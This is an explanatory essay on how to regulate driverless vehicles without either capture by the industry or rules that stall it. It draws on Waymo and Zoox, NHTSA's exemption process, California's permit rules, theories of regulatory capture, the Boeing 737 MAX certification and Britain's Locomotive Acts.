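# Writing rules for driverless vehicles that neither serve the industry nor stall it

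## What does a rule for driverless vehicles have to decide, and who decides it?

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that drives itself on public roads with no human driver on board. Its automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that do the driving. Cameras, radar and usually lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) send data to a computer, which locates the vehicle, predicts what nearby people and cars will do next, then steers, brakes and accelerates. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the best-known operator and sells rides through a phone app, much as Uber does with human drivers.

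Engineers describe degrees of automation using a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the car can steer and hold its speed, but a human has to supervise constantly. At Level 3, the system drives while a human stays ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits and must reach a safe stop on its own if something fails. Level 5 would be Level 4 without the limits.

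Waymo's vehicles are Level 4, and drivers of Level 2 cars sometimes behave as if theirs were too. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, blamed two fatal crashes on drivers who had relied too heavily on Level 2 systems, according to Covington (2026), a law firm that advises the car industry. A rule for a Level 2 car is still mostly about a human's attention, whereas a Level 4 car has no human driver for such a rule to cover.

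A Level 4 vehicle is limited to its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its maker designed it to drive or a regulator allows it to. Passengers mostly see the domain as a map. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes Waymo widening that map in five markets within about a week in October, which let Los Angeles riders go as far south as Torrance.

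A map of where driverless vehicles may operate doesn't cover all the conditions they will meet there. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals in San Francisco on streets Waymo's vehicles drove every day, and the fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. These figures come from the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

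A "driverless" vehicle may also depend on people working remotely. A remote assistant advises the vehicle when it meets something it cannot handle, while the ADS keeps driving, whereas a remote driver drives the vehicle. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, about four for every hundred rides.

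### How large the services are

Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, all of them covered by a recall, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). A spokesperson cited by the research firm FutureSearch put the volume at over half a million trips a week in mid-November. That figure has barely changed since March. In California alone, Hubbard's data show 1,528,823 rides in September, 50% more than a year before.

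By its own count, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. FutureSearch puts the pace by late November at about six million miles a week. Americans drive over three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in ten thousand. That share may grow quickly. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) attributes the plan in its title to unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor.

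The Chinese company Baidu runs the other very large service, Apollo Go. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a news report on Baidu's results, the service covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and had a presence in 30 cities by October. The 30 probably include places such as London, where the company is still testing.

### Why the old law fits badly

American road law developed with the federal government regulating the vehicle and the states regulating the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. The states issue licences, write the traffic code and punish people who break it. A carmaker never had to show that its car would yield to a pedestrian, because yielding was the driver's job. A driverless vehicle is its own driver, and under the old division neither NHTSA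 nor the states had to judge how well a machine drives.

Part of the federal problem is the wording of the standards. Their drafters assumed a human would be in the front seat, so one standard requires that the driver can see which gear the car is in, others cover defrosting and wiping the windshield, and another requires a tire label on the "driver's side". Covington lists several NHTSA proposals from March to June 2026 to waive or reword such requirements for vehicles without manual controls.

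NHTSA's brake proposal would drop the requirement for a hand or foot control and keep the same stopping distances. The agency noted that whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment is a separate question about the performance of the automated driving system (ADS). As of mid-2026 no federal standard covered this, and rewording the existing standards does not fill that larger gap.

A state driving test works because the examiner can assume that someone who can merge and park will almost certainly also recognise a child chasing a ball, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Twenty minutes of good driving by software doesn't justify the same assumption. Punishment is also hard to apply to driverless vehicles. Since 2026, a California police officer who sees one break a traffic law can send its manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance", but according to the Assembly's paper, the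 notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver pays fines and can eventually lose the licence.

A rule for driverless vehicles has to decide whether a vehicle may go on the road and on what evidence, where and when it may drive, what its operator must disclose, and what happens when the vehicle does something wrong. Regulators have six main tools for this.

| Tool | How it works | Who holds it in the United States |
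|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | An authority examines a type of vehicle, and the maker may sell it only after the authority agrees. | Nobody, for ordinary cars |
| Self-certification, then recall | The maker itself declares that the vehicle meets the standards and sells it; the regulator looks for defects afterwards and can force a remedy. | NHTSA |
| Permit | An operator may test or carry passengers only while it holds a permission that the agency can suspend or withdraw. | States, to very different degrees |
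| Exemption | The regulator lets a maker sell a limited number of vehicles that depart from a standard. | NHTSA |
| Crash reporting | Companies must tell the regulator about crashes, which shows it where to look. | NHTSA and some states |
| Liability after harm | An injured person sues, and the prospect of paying damages gives the maker a reason to take care beforehand. | Courts, mostly under state law |

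In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and one country's approval generally allows it to be sold in the others. In the United States, a manufacturer needs no such approval, provided its vehicle meets the standards.

### Who holds the powers in the United States

Because of that last condition, Waymo's Jaguars, which still have a steering wheel and pedals, can meet the existing federal standards, and no federal official has to decide that the ADS drives well enough before it carries the public. Zoox builds a vehicle with no manual controls, so it needs an exemption, and in September 2025 it applied for one from parts of eight standards. NHTSA can generally grant an exemption only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies, and then only for limited numbers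 and a limited time. Covington reported that the agency had not decided by mid-2026. Oddly, then, a company needs federal approval to remove the steering wheel but not to put the ADS in charge of driving, which is harder to judge.

The federal government regulates the driving itself mostly after vehicles are on the road. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes, and it opens investigations based on those reports. In May 2026 it began investigating Avride's ADS after crashes in Texas that involved changing lanes, responding to other vehicles or responding to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before the Assembly's June hearing, according to the Assembly's paper. If NHTSA finds a defect, the remedy can be new software. In August 2024, for example, it closed an inquiry into sudden hard braking by vehicles from Cruise,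 a General Motors subsidiary, after Cruise issued a software recall.

States decide whether driverless vehicles may operate on their roads, and California has gone furthest in writing rules for this. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (the California DMV) issues permits in stages, first for testing with a human at the wheel, then for testing without one, then for deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services. Hubbard notes that the commission approved Waymo's expansion to an area spanning 18 counties in August 2026. Cities have much less say. When San Francisco's transportation authority objected to Waymo's plans in January 2023, citing a series of emergency calls about obstructed traffic, its recourse was to write to the commission and ask it to refuse.

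In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways because they had been entering lanes closed for construction. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, including those where the DMV has no authority, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Within days of the ban, Waymo also filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for the closed lanes and one for how its vehicles responded to people directing traffic by hand, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. California responded to the closed-lane fault by limiting where the vehicles could drive, while the federal recall treated it as a defect to repair. Until its regulations of April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also limit the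 number of vehicles, the hours, the area or the type of road.

Congress may change this division of authority. A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would require makers to prepare a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and let them certify it themselves. According to a lawyer's analysis summarised in the trade publication Smart Cities Dive (2026), states and cities could no longer regulate a vehicle once its safety case was on file with NHTSA, though they might keep some rules for vehicles already in use. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, with its Democratic co-sponsor voting against it, and it was still pending in mid-2026.

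### Two ways to get the rule wrong

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated interest or its rival steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. It can happen without bribery or lies. Suppose a state wants operators to report every time a vehicle blocks a lane, and asks the largest operator how long a stop should last before it counts. The company proposes fifteen minutes, and its engineers support the number with real data on how long it takes to send someone out. The rule passes, but the reports come in nearly empty because the company's vehicles usually move again within ten minutes. When the fire department complains about blocked streets, it has no statistics to support the complaint.

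An overbroad rule forbids or burdens much more than is needed to prevent the harm it targets. For example, if a driverless vehicle hit a cyclist on a wet night, the legislature might respond by requiring a trained human behind the wheel of every driverless vehicle at all times. That might prevent a similar crash, but it would also end driverless service in dry daylight and require a paid driver on a shuttle that circles a hospital campus at 15 miles an hour.

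A rule can fail in both ways at once, since a strict one may suit a company that has already met it and wants to keep newcomers out. More often, guarding against one failure exposes the regulator to the other, because the makers have much of the knowledge needed to write the rule. California's April 2026 regulations, for example, require a company testing vehicles to report any braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and reduces speed by 3 metres per second or more, on roads with a limit of 35 miles an hour or higher. Lower thresholds would produce so many reports of ordinary stops that the important ones would be hard to find. Higher ones would miss cars that brake hard for no reason and get hit from behind, and rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. The people with enough driving logs to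 tell a good threshold from a bad one mostly work for the makers.

The same goes for facts about what happens on the street. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV knew of vehicles stuck in traffic only from social media and news reports. The new notice of noncompliance has a similar weakness. The officer leaves it in the vehicle and the manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, but nothing obliges the police to send the DMV a copy. An agency in that position can either keep its distance from the companies and guess at the numbers, or use company figures that it has little means of checking.

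The law firm Covington told clients that the next year and a half offered "a window of uncommon opportunity for industry to help shape vehicle safety rules". Anyone may file comments with an agency, and they are often useful. Zoox's request for an exemption drew more than a hundred. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability groups supported the request, while labour organisations criticised it. But commenters who have never seen Zoox's test data can say little about how well the vehicle drives.

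## How do rules come to serve the companies they govern?

Rules come to favor the companies they govern partly because those companies know more than the regulators. An older explanation focuses on money and votes. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation as it would any other asset, and that the rules work mainly for its benefit.

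Suppose a rule is worth $20 million a year to one driverless operator and costs Californians the same amount in higher fares and slower streets. Each of the state's 39 million residents loses about 50 cents. The operator will pay lawyers and lobbyists to win the rule, while hardly any resident will take the time to learn that it exists. Elections don't correct this, in Stigler's account, because voters choose rarely and on every issue at once. A legislator who turns an industry down gets little credit from the public and may face a well-funded opponent. Stigler therefore saw no point in scolding officials. Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucks, for favouring the railways, and he thought this made as little sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries.

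### Why a company might want a strict rule

A cash subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it, so an established industry would often rather have the government keep newcomers out. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek this protection. By the time he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

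A demanding approval test for driverless vehicles can have the same effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose a state required 50 million miles without a human driver before a company could carry passengers. Waymo drives that far in a little over eight weeks. A start-up with 50 vehicles, each covering 1,000 miles a week, would need 19 years before it could collect any fares. Fixed costs are also a heavier burden for small companies. Spread over a year's trips, a $50 million audit would cost about $2 a trip for Waymo, which provides half a million trips a week, and nearly $200 a trip for a company that provides 5,000 a week.

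Once the largest company has passed such a test, it has a reason to defend it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses an example from the economist Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to workplace limits on cotton dust after they had paid to comply. Viscusi presumed that the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss thought he had concluded this too quickly, since a rule can also survive because American law is hard to change or because the public likes it. The 50-million-mile test might even be necessary for safety. A legislature can also favor small firms, which have votes and sympathy. When the federal government rationed oil imports, it gave the smallest refiners the largest quotas relative to their size.

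A rival industry can also capture the same regulator and use it to restrict the companies it governs. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A truck does no extra damage to a road by stopping at a second station. Comparing states, Stigler found higher weight limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the railways' hauls were long and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good.

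Taxi owners and truck drivers are in roughly the same position as the railways were. A taxi association that can't get driverless vehicles banned may still get a cap on fleet size, a minimum fare or a bar on airport pick-ups, and it can defend each as a measure against congestion. A union that wants a human on board every truck can argue for safety while also protecting jobs, and may sincerely care about both. Carpenter and Moss hold that a union or an activist group can also capture a regulator, if it pulls policy toward something it values more than the public does. The two sides' influence doesn't cancel out. If the largest operator wins an expensive test and the taxi association wins a cap on new fleets, both rules harm riders.

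Stigler's own evidence was thin. A critic in ProMarket, a publication of the Chicago research centre named after him, objected that the article rested on two brief case studies and basic regressions with no robustness checks. Airline deregulation also went against the theory. In 1978 Congress ended the aeronautics board's control over which airlines could fly where, although the established airlines stood to lose a lot.

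### Influence without bribes

A company can dominate the writing of a rule without persuading the officials who write it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, traced this problem to the well-meant principle that a US agency must consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule. A court may strike the rule down if the agency has ignored a serious comment, and nothing limits a comment's length. A company with engineers and lawyers can therefore send more data, memos and objections than a safety charity with two employees can read. The charity drops out, partly because donors won't pay for an argument about sensor tolerances. The agency is then left dealing only with the company, which is also the party most likely to sue. According to Wagner, this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the company isn't trying to overwhelm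 anyone.

Wagner's figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air pollution. Before publishing each proposal, the agency recorded on average 153 contacts with industry, nine with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then sent more than three quarters of the formal comments. Between the proposal and the final rule, the agency made on average more than ten changes that weakened the rule and two that strengthened it. A weakening change may correct a mistake, so the count doesn't measure what the public lost. Rules for driverless vehicles look at least as vulnerable to industry influence, since manufacturers hold most of the driving data.

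Companies can also gain influence when people move between industry and government. An official who hopes for a job with a company may go easy on it, and one who used to work there has friends to call. This movement also has an innocent explanation, since few people understand a new technology and companies and agencies recruit from the same small pool.

Regulators can also come to share the industry's outlook. Engstrom (2013), writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, contrasts Stigler's structural account with theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry persuades its regulators to think as it does. An official who has spent years in meetings with engineers may see a stalled driverless vehicle as a software fault awaiting an update, while a fire chief sees a blocked street. This kind of capture is hard to detect because the official sincerely holds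 the industry's view.

### What would prove capture

According to Carpenter and Moss, anyone who accuses an industry of capturing policy must define the public interest in terms that others could dispute, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The fact that the industry profited from a rule does not prove capture.

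Capture is hard to prove. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the commission would come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what Olney expected. Even for the aeronautics board, which they consider the closest American case, they found it hard to prove the airlines' intent and action.

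The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) reports on a panel where the law professor Sidney Shapiro favoured inferring capture when an agency frequently adopts the proposals of the companies it regulates. This test doesn't require proof of motive, but it would also count an agency as captured when the companies' proposals were right.

The public interest is hard to define for driverless vehicles. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested taking it from the statutes Congress has passed. NHTSA's founding law of 1966 aims to reduce crashes, deaths and injuries. In a report to Congress, NHTSA quotes a congressional committee that has since called it critical for the agency to modernise its rules, so that the country can deploy the technology safely and "not cede leadership to global competitors". So a rule that speeds deployment can still serve the public interest,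 unless it leaves the agency unable to tell whether the vehicles are safe.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the distorted rule than with none, from strong capture, where it would be better to scrap or replace the rule. They call an industry's success in loosening rules or their enforcement "corrosive capture", and think it has been the more common kind in recent decades. One of their examples is federal preemption, in which a national rule displaces stricter state ones. Banking regulators used preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s to shield national banks from state mortgage laws, and the SELF DRIVE Act would apply it to driverless vehicles.

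The flood of paper Wagner describes does not meet this test if nobody intended it, though the resulting rule may be just as lopsided. Intent matters a great deal to anyone accusing a named company, but hardly at all to an agency choosing its precautions.

### Google in Nevada and California

Google began the project that became Waymo before any state had a law on driverless vehicles. In January 2011 David Goldwater, a Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, suggested to one of the project's leaders that the company start in Nevada, whose legislature preferred light regulation, instead of California. Google hired him. According to the Associated Press's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014), Nevada's governor and other policymakers were enthusiastic after test rides, and the driverless-car bill passed before the carmakers, its most likely opponents, could influence it.

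Nevada's motor vehicle department had a few months to write rules for a technology its staff did not know. David Estrada, a Google lawyer, travelled to Carson City for the meetings. Bruce Breslow, who ran the department, said Estrada's suggestions made the rules far shorter and less onerous. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar then at Stanford, described a drafting session at which Google, not the department, answered the car industry's suggestions, and said it "wasn't always clear who was leading."

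Google's actions and their purpose are on record, and few companies can have had more say in their own regulation. The evidence shows extraordinary access, but not that the rules moved away from the public interest. Nevada had no earlier rule for Google to weaken. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2011) welcomed the bill because it would create a process to test and certify the vehicles, though it found the bill's definition of an autonomous vehicle unclear and even circular. To show capture, someone would have to find a safeguard that Estrada's suggestions removed and explain why the public needed it. Breslow's enthusiasm also dated from an exhibit at the 1964 World's Fair, so he might have written light rules without Google's help.

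In California the following year, Howard Posner, an analyst for the Assembly's transportation committee, did identify a safeguard. He objected that the state's bill would let vehicles operate with no human present, and argued that lawmakers should wait to allow this until the technology could handle it. When the bill's sponsor, Senator Alex Padilla, declined to change it, Posner inferred that Google was unwilling. Padilla replied that Google's profile had helped the bill but that his own office made the decisions. Leaving out the safeguard had little practical effect, because the California DMV did not allow testing without a human in the vehicle until 2018. Other interests also lobbied on the bill. Carmakers asked not to be liable when Google's equipment failed on one of their cars, but the state's trial lawyers succeeded in keeping them liable.

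### From NHTSA to Google

The best-documented case in Washington is that of Ron Medford, NHTSA's deputy head. He dealt with Google through 2012, while the company was lobbying several states, and invited the engineer running its driverless project to call "whenever you want". Soon afterwards he joined Google as the project's director of safety. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Enlisted Obama Officials to Lobby States on Driverless Cars* (2016), which draws on emails and government records, counted at least two dozen meetings between Google and NHTSA from 2011 to 2016. It also found that at least five senior officials who had worked on driverless policy left for Google, its lobbying firms or trade associations it supported. In February 2016 NHTSA advised that software could count as a vehicle's "driver" under federal law, largely as Google had argued.

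The Tech Transparency Project is a campaign group whose funders then included Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, so its framing deserves some skepticism, but the emails are harder to discount. Medford had been gone for about three years when NHTSA issued its 2016 advice, and the advice has an obvious defence, since only the software could be the driver in a car with no human controls. Proving capture would require evidence that Medford softened a decision while Google was recruiting, or that the advice strained the statute. Carpenter and Moss make the same point about a telecommunications commissioner who joined a regulated company just over a year after a run of industry-friendly decisions, where they find the suspicion reasonable but well short of proof.

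### The 2025 cuts at NHTSA

In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk, dismissed three of the seven people at NHTSA who oversaw driverless-vehicle safety. Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025), summarising a Washington Post report, quoted a dismissed engineer as saying that very few federal staff had been able to understand the technology and that such staff were now "almost nonexistent". Musk runs Tesla, which NHTSA was investigating at the time. *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* (Condon, 2025) noted that Musk had accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology, and that Tesla had criticised the order requiring it to report crashes.

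No lobbyist in Nevada had the power to dismiss the regulator's staff. The motive is plain too, but intent is harder to establish, because the February firings hit probationary workers across the government, and NHTSA's automation office, set up only in 2023, probably had many of them. Later departures somewhat weaken the case that this was general cost-cutting. By July NHTSA was losing more than a quarter of its employees, according to Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (2025), while the Department of Transportation as a whole shrank by about 7%. Many of them took early retirement, however, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the department had cut no safety-critical staff. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) put the agency at 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024.

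It is also unclear whether policy moved away from the public interest. NHTSA kept the crash-reporting order, which watchdogs had feared it would abolish, but made it less burdensome. The law firm Foley counted more than 30 investigations that the agency had opened or upgraded since January 2025. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit that day of the data Tesla had used to certify the car, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By July 2026 the administration was also drafting requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA was slow to write rules even before the cuts. Legis1 notes that Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and that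 by 2022 the agency had finished six, all of them late.

An interested party had the motive and the means to weaken oversight of driverless vehicles, which makes this episode closer to capture than the Nevada case, but nobody has linked the choice of those three people to that motive. Either way, fewer people are left to read what Tesla submits.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of a regulator delegating a safety review to the company under review comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing those employees worked in a unit that the company staffed, paid and managed. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing when certification of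 the 737 MAX began, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to a 2020 timeline by the transportation department's inspector general.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the first design, MCAS could move the tail by 0.6 degrees, and only when two kinds of sensor reading agreed. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to lower speeds, raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees and left it dependent on a single sensor. Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment, and some of the agency's engineers learned of the higher limit only after the first crash.

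Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and counter it within about four seconds. The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep MCAS obscure. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. In March 2016 it asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

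On October 29, 2018, a bad sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and the crew lost control. The FAA had issued a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying when, that December, its own analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346.

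The decision on pilot training comes about as close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard as any regulatory episode is likely to. The FAA's statutory purpose is safety, yet pilots flew without knowing about a system that could overpower them. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. A jury later acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged. The case is less clear for delegation. Boeing lobbied for a law that pushed the FAA to delegate even more, and Congress passed it in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash. But the FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017, so that law can't explain what went wrong. The agency had delegated for decades, largely because it lacked engineers.

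Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it. Before it delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must itself check the feature's underlying assumptions about how people will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and supervisors who pressure delegated employees can be fined. The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024, a month after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It found that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against delegated employees through pay and furlough rankings.

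American carmakers have more freedom than Boeing had, because they certify their own vehicles. Under the draft SELF DRIVE Act, they would also certify their own safety cases.

### When influence makes a rule better

Congress kept delegation after the MAX because the FAA could not replace the manufacturers' engineers. The general argument for allowing industry influence is that a company will spend more on collecting data if it thinks the regulator might change its mind. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* (2016) similarly argues that openness to industry influence can improve rules by drawing out what companies know. One official quoted by Wagner said that without industry's early help, the agency would be "looking at various textbooks and writing rules that are ridiculous".

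The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* lists errors of fact and practical obstacles among the reasons NHTSA may reconsider a rule after comments. NHTSA's handling of a recent rule on seat-belt reminders suggests that it can still judge requests individually. Manufacturers asked for more time and several revisions, warning that they might have to delay or cancel models. In April 2026, as Covington reports, NHTSA put off compliance until September 2028, which gave carmakers two extra years for front seats and one for rear seats. It refused most of the revisions. One of these was a change to the visual warnings in driverless vehicles without a driver's seat, which it refused because the question was outside the rule's scope and needed more study.

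NHTSA could test the claim about lead times against suppliers' schedules and its own experience with earlier rules. The FAA could have tested Boeing's four-second assumption by timing a few ordinary airline crews in a simulator.

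## When do rules stall the industry, and what does delay cost?

An agency that resists every company it regulates can still write a bad rule, one that forbids safe vehicles along with dangerous ones. Regulators may write such a rule without wanting to stop the technology, because they have older vehicles in mind or are putting off a hard question. The cost is hard to see because a service that never started produces no complaints or crash reports. Estimating it means working out what companies would have done without the rule.

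### Britain's Locomotive Acts

In the 1860s the self-propelled vehicles on British roads were mostly traction engines, steam machines weighing several tons that hauled loads and farm equipment. They broke up road surfaces and frightened horses. In 1861 Parliament limited them to 10 miles an hour on open roads and 5 in towns. The Locomotives Act of 1865 cut those limits to 4 and 2 and required a crew of at least three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag, warning riders and helping them get their horses past.

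This was a heavy but defensible burden for a ten-ton engine on a road full of horses. The act was too broad, however, because it covered practically anything that moved under its own power. In *Parkyns v Priest* (1881), a court held that a steam tricycle was a locomotive, so it needed the same crew as a traction engine. Parliament had dropped the flag in 1878 and let the walker stay 20 yards ahead, but it had kept the crew and the speed limits. It did not free vehicles under three tons from the walker until 1896, when it also raised their limit to 14 miles an hour, which officials promptly lowered to 12.

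Carl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, and French firms were selling cars by the early 1890s. Popular histories often blame the Locomotive Acts for Britain's later start, and they are partly right. Investors registered the British Daimler company in January 1896, months before Parliament relaxed the law, which suggests that they were waiting for the change. But the acts can't have held back a car industry for more than a few years, because hardly anyone anywhere was making cars for sale before about 1890. They may have discouraged inventors before that, though that effect can't be measured.

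Patent disputes and engineers' priorities also slowed British carmakers. Harry Lawson, the promoter behind British Daimler, bought up patents and demanded royalties from other makers until he lost in court in 1901. The economic historian S. B. Saul, in *The Motor Industry in Britain to 1914* (1962), put much of the blame on engineers who cared more about the car than about how to produce it cheaply. By 1913 British factories made about 34,000 vehicles a year, against about 45,000 in France, fewer in Germany and nearly half a million in America. A law that Parliament had relaxed 17 years earlier can't explain much of the gap with America.

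### Federal standards that assume a driver

Until NHTSA rewrites the standards that assume a driver, the maker of a vehicle without pedals or mirrors needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists the four possible grounds. A maker can claim economic hardship, show that the exemption would help it develop a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, or show that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

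The law caps the exemption at 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, unless it is granted for hardship. A company that had proved its vehicle was ten times safer than an ordinary car could still add only 2,500 a year, a little over half the fleet Waymo already runs. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the cap in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never voted on it.

The process was also slow. General Motors asked in January 2018 to deploy a car without a steering wheel. NHTSA took 14 months to ask the public for comments, and GM withdrew the request in 2020. GM also withdrew a later request, and Ford withdrew one, both after long delays, according to the trade site EVMagz. NHTSA did grant Nuro an exemption in 2020 for a low-speed delivery vehicle that carries no people.

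NHTSA says the delays arose because it used to write a single set of terms for an exempted vehicle's whole life. A driverless vehicle's operating domain and software keep changing, so officials had to predict what it might be doing years later. They also had to ask applicants repeatedly for missing information.

An older gap in the rules also put American factories at a disadvantage. NHTSA can exempt vehicles more quickly for research and demonstrations, but until April 2025 it did this only for imports, and companies building prototypes in the United States had no equivalent route. From 2016 through 2025, it exempted more than 460 imported driverless vehicles for over 360 projects. NHTSA says it never intended this disparity.

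In June 2025 NHTSA changed how it handles commercial exemptions. The grant now includes a lasting condition that puts the vehicles under the agency's supervision, and a separate operational authorization sets out what they may do for now. The company can start work at once under the first authorization and ask for a wider one later, and NHTSA can change the terms without repeating the whole exemption process. Officials therefore need to judge only what the vehicle can do today.

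### The Zoox exemption

Amazon's Zoox first tried to avoid the exemption process by certifying that its vehicle met the federal standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023. Zoox maintained that it had certified in good faith, but NHTSA held that the standards required hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. In August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox a demonstration exemption and closed the investigation. One condition required the company to remove or cover its statements that the vehicle complied.

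The demonstration exemption let Zoox give rides but not charge for them, so it applied for a commercial one. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced that exemption, the first commercial one for a passenger vehicle with no manual controls. It runs for two years and covers the eight standards Zoox had named, on the ground that the vehicle is equally safe overall (NHTSA notice of the grant, 2026). Zoox may deploy 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell any to the public, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication.

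*NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists many of the conditions on Zoox's authorization. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. The vehicles can't operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an adult. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software releases and report every month on lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the automated driving system disengaged. NHTSA can narrow or withdraw the authorization, and it can order the whole fleet to stop if it sees an imminent danger. Carrier Management adds that the remote staff must be in the United States and that Zoox must publish maps of where its vehicles operate.

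These conditions have little to do with the eight standards. Monthly reports on lane departures, for example, are not needed to make up for a missing windshield wiper. NHTSA has used its power over equipment to supervise driving, for which it has no standard yet, and Baker Donelson notes that the agency wants the data to help write one. The supervision looks reasonable for Zoox, which only weeks earlier had recalled all 105 of its vehicles after one drove into a fire scene, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*. Waymo, with a fleet about 40 times as large, needs no operational authorization because its cars have steering wheels.

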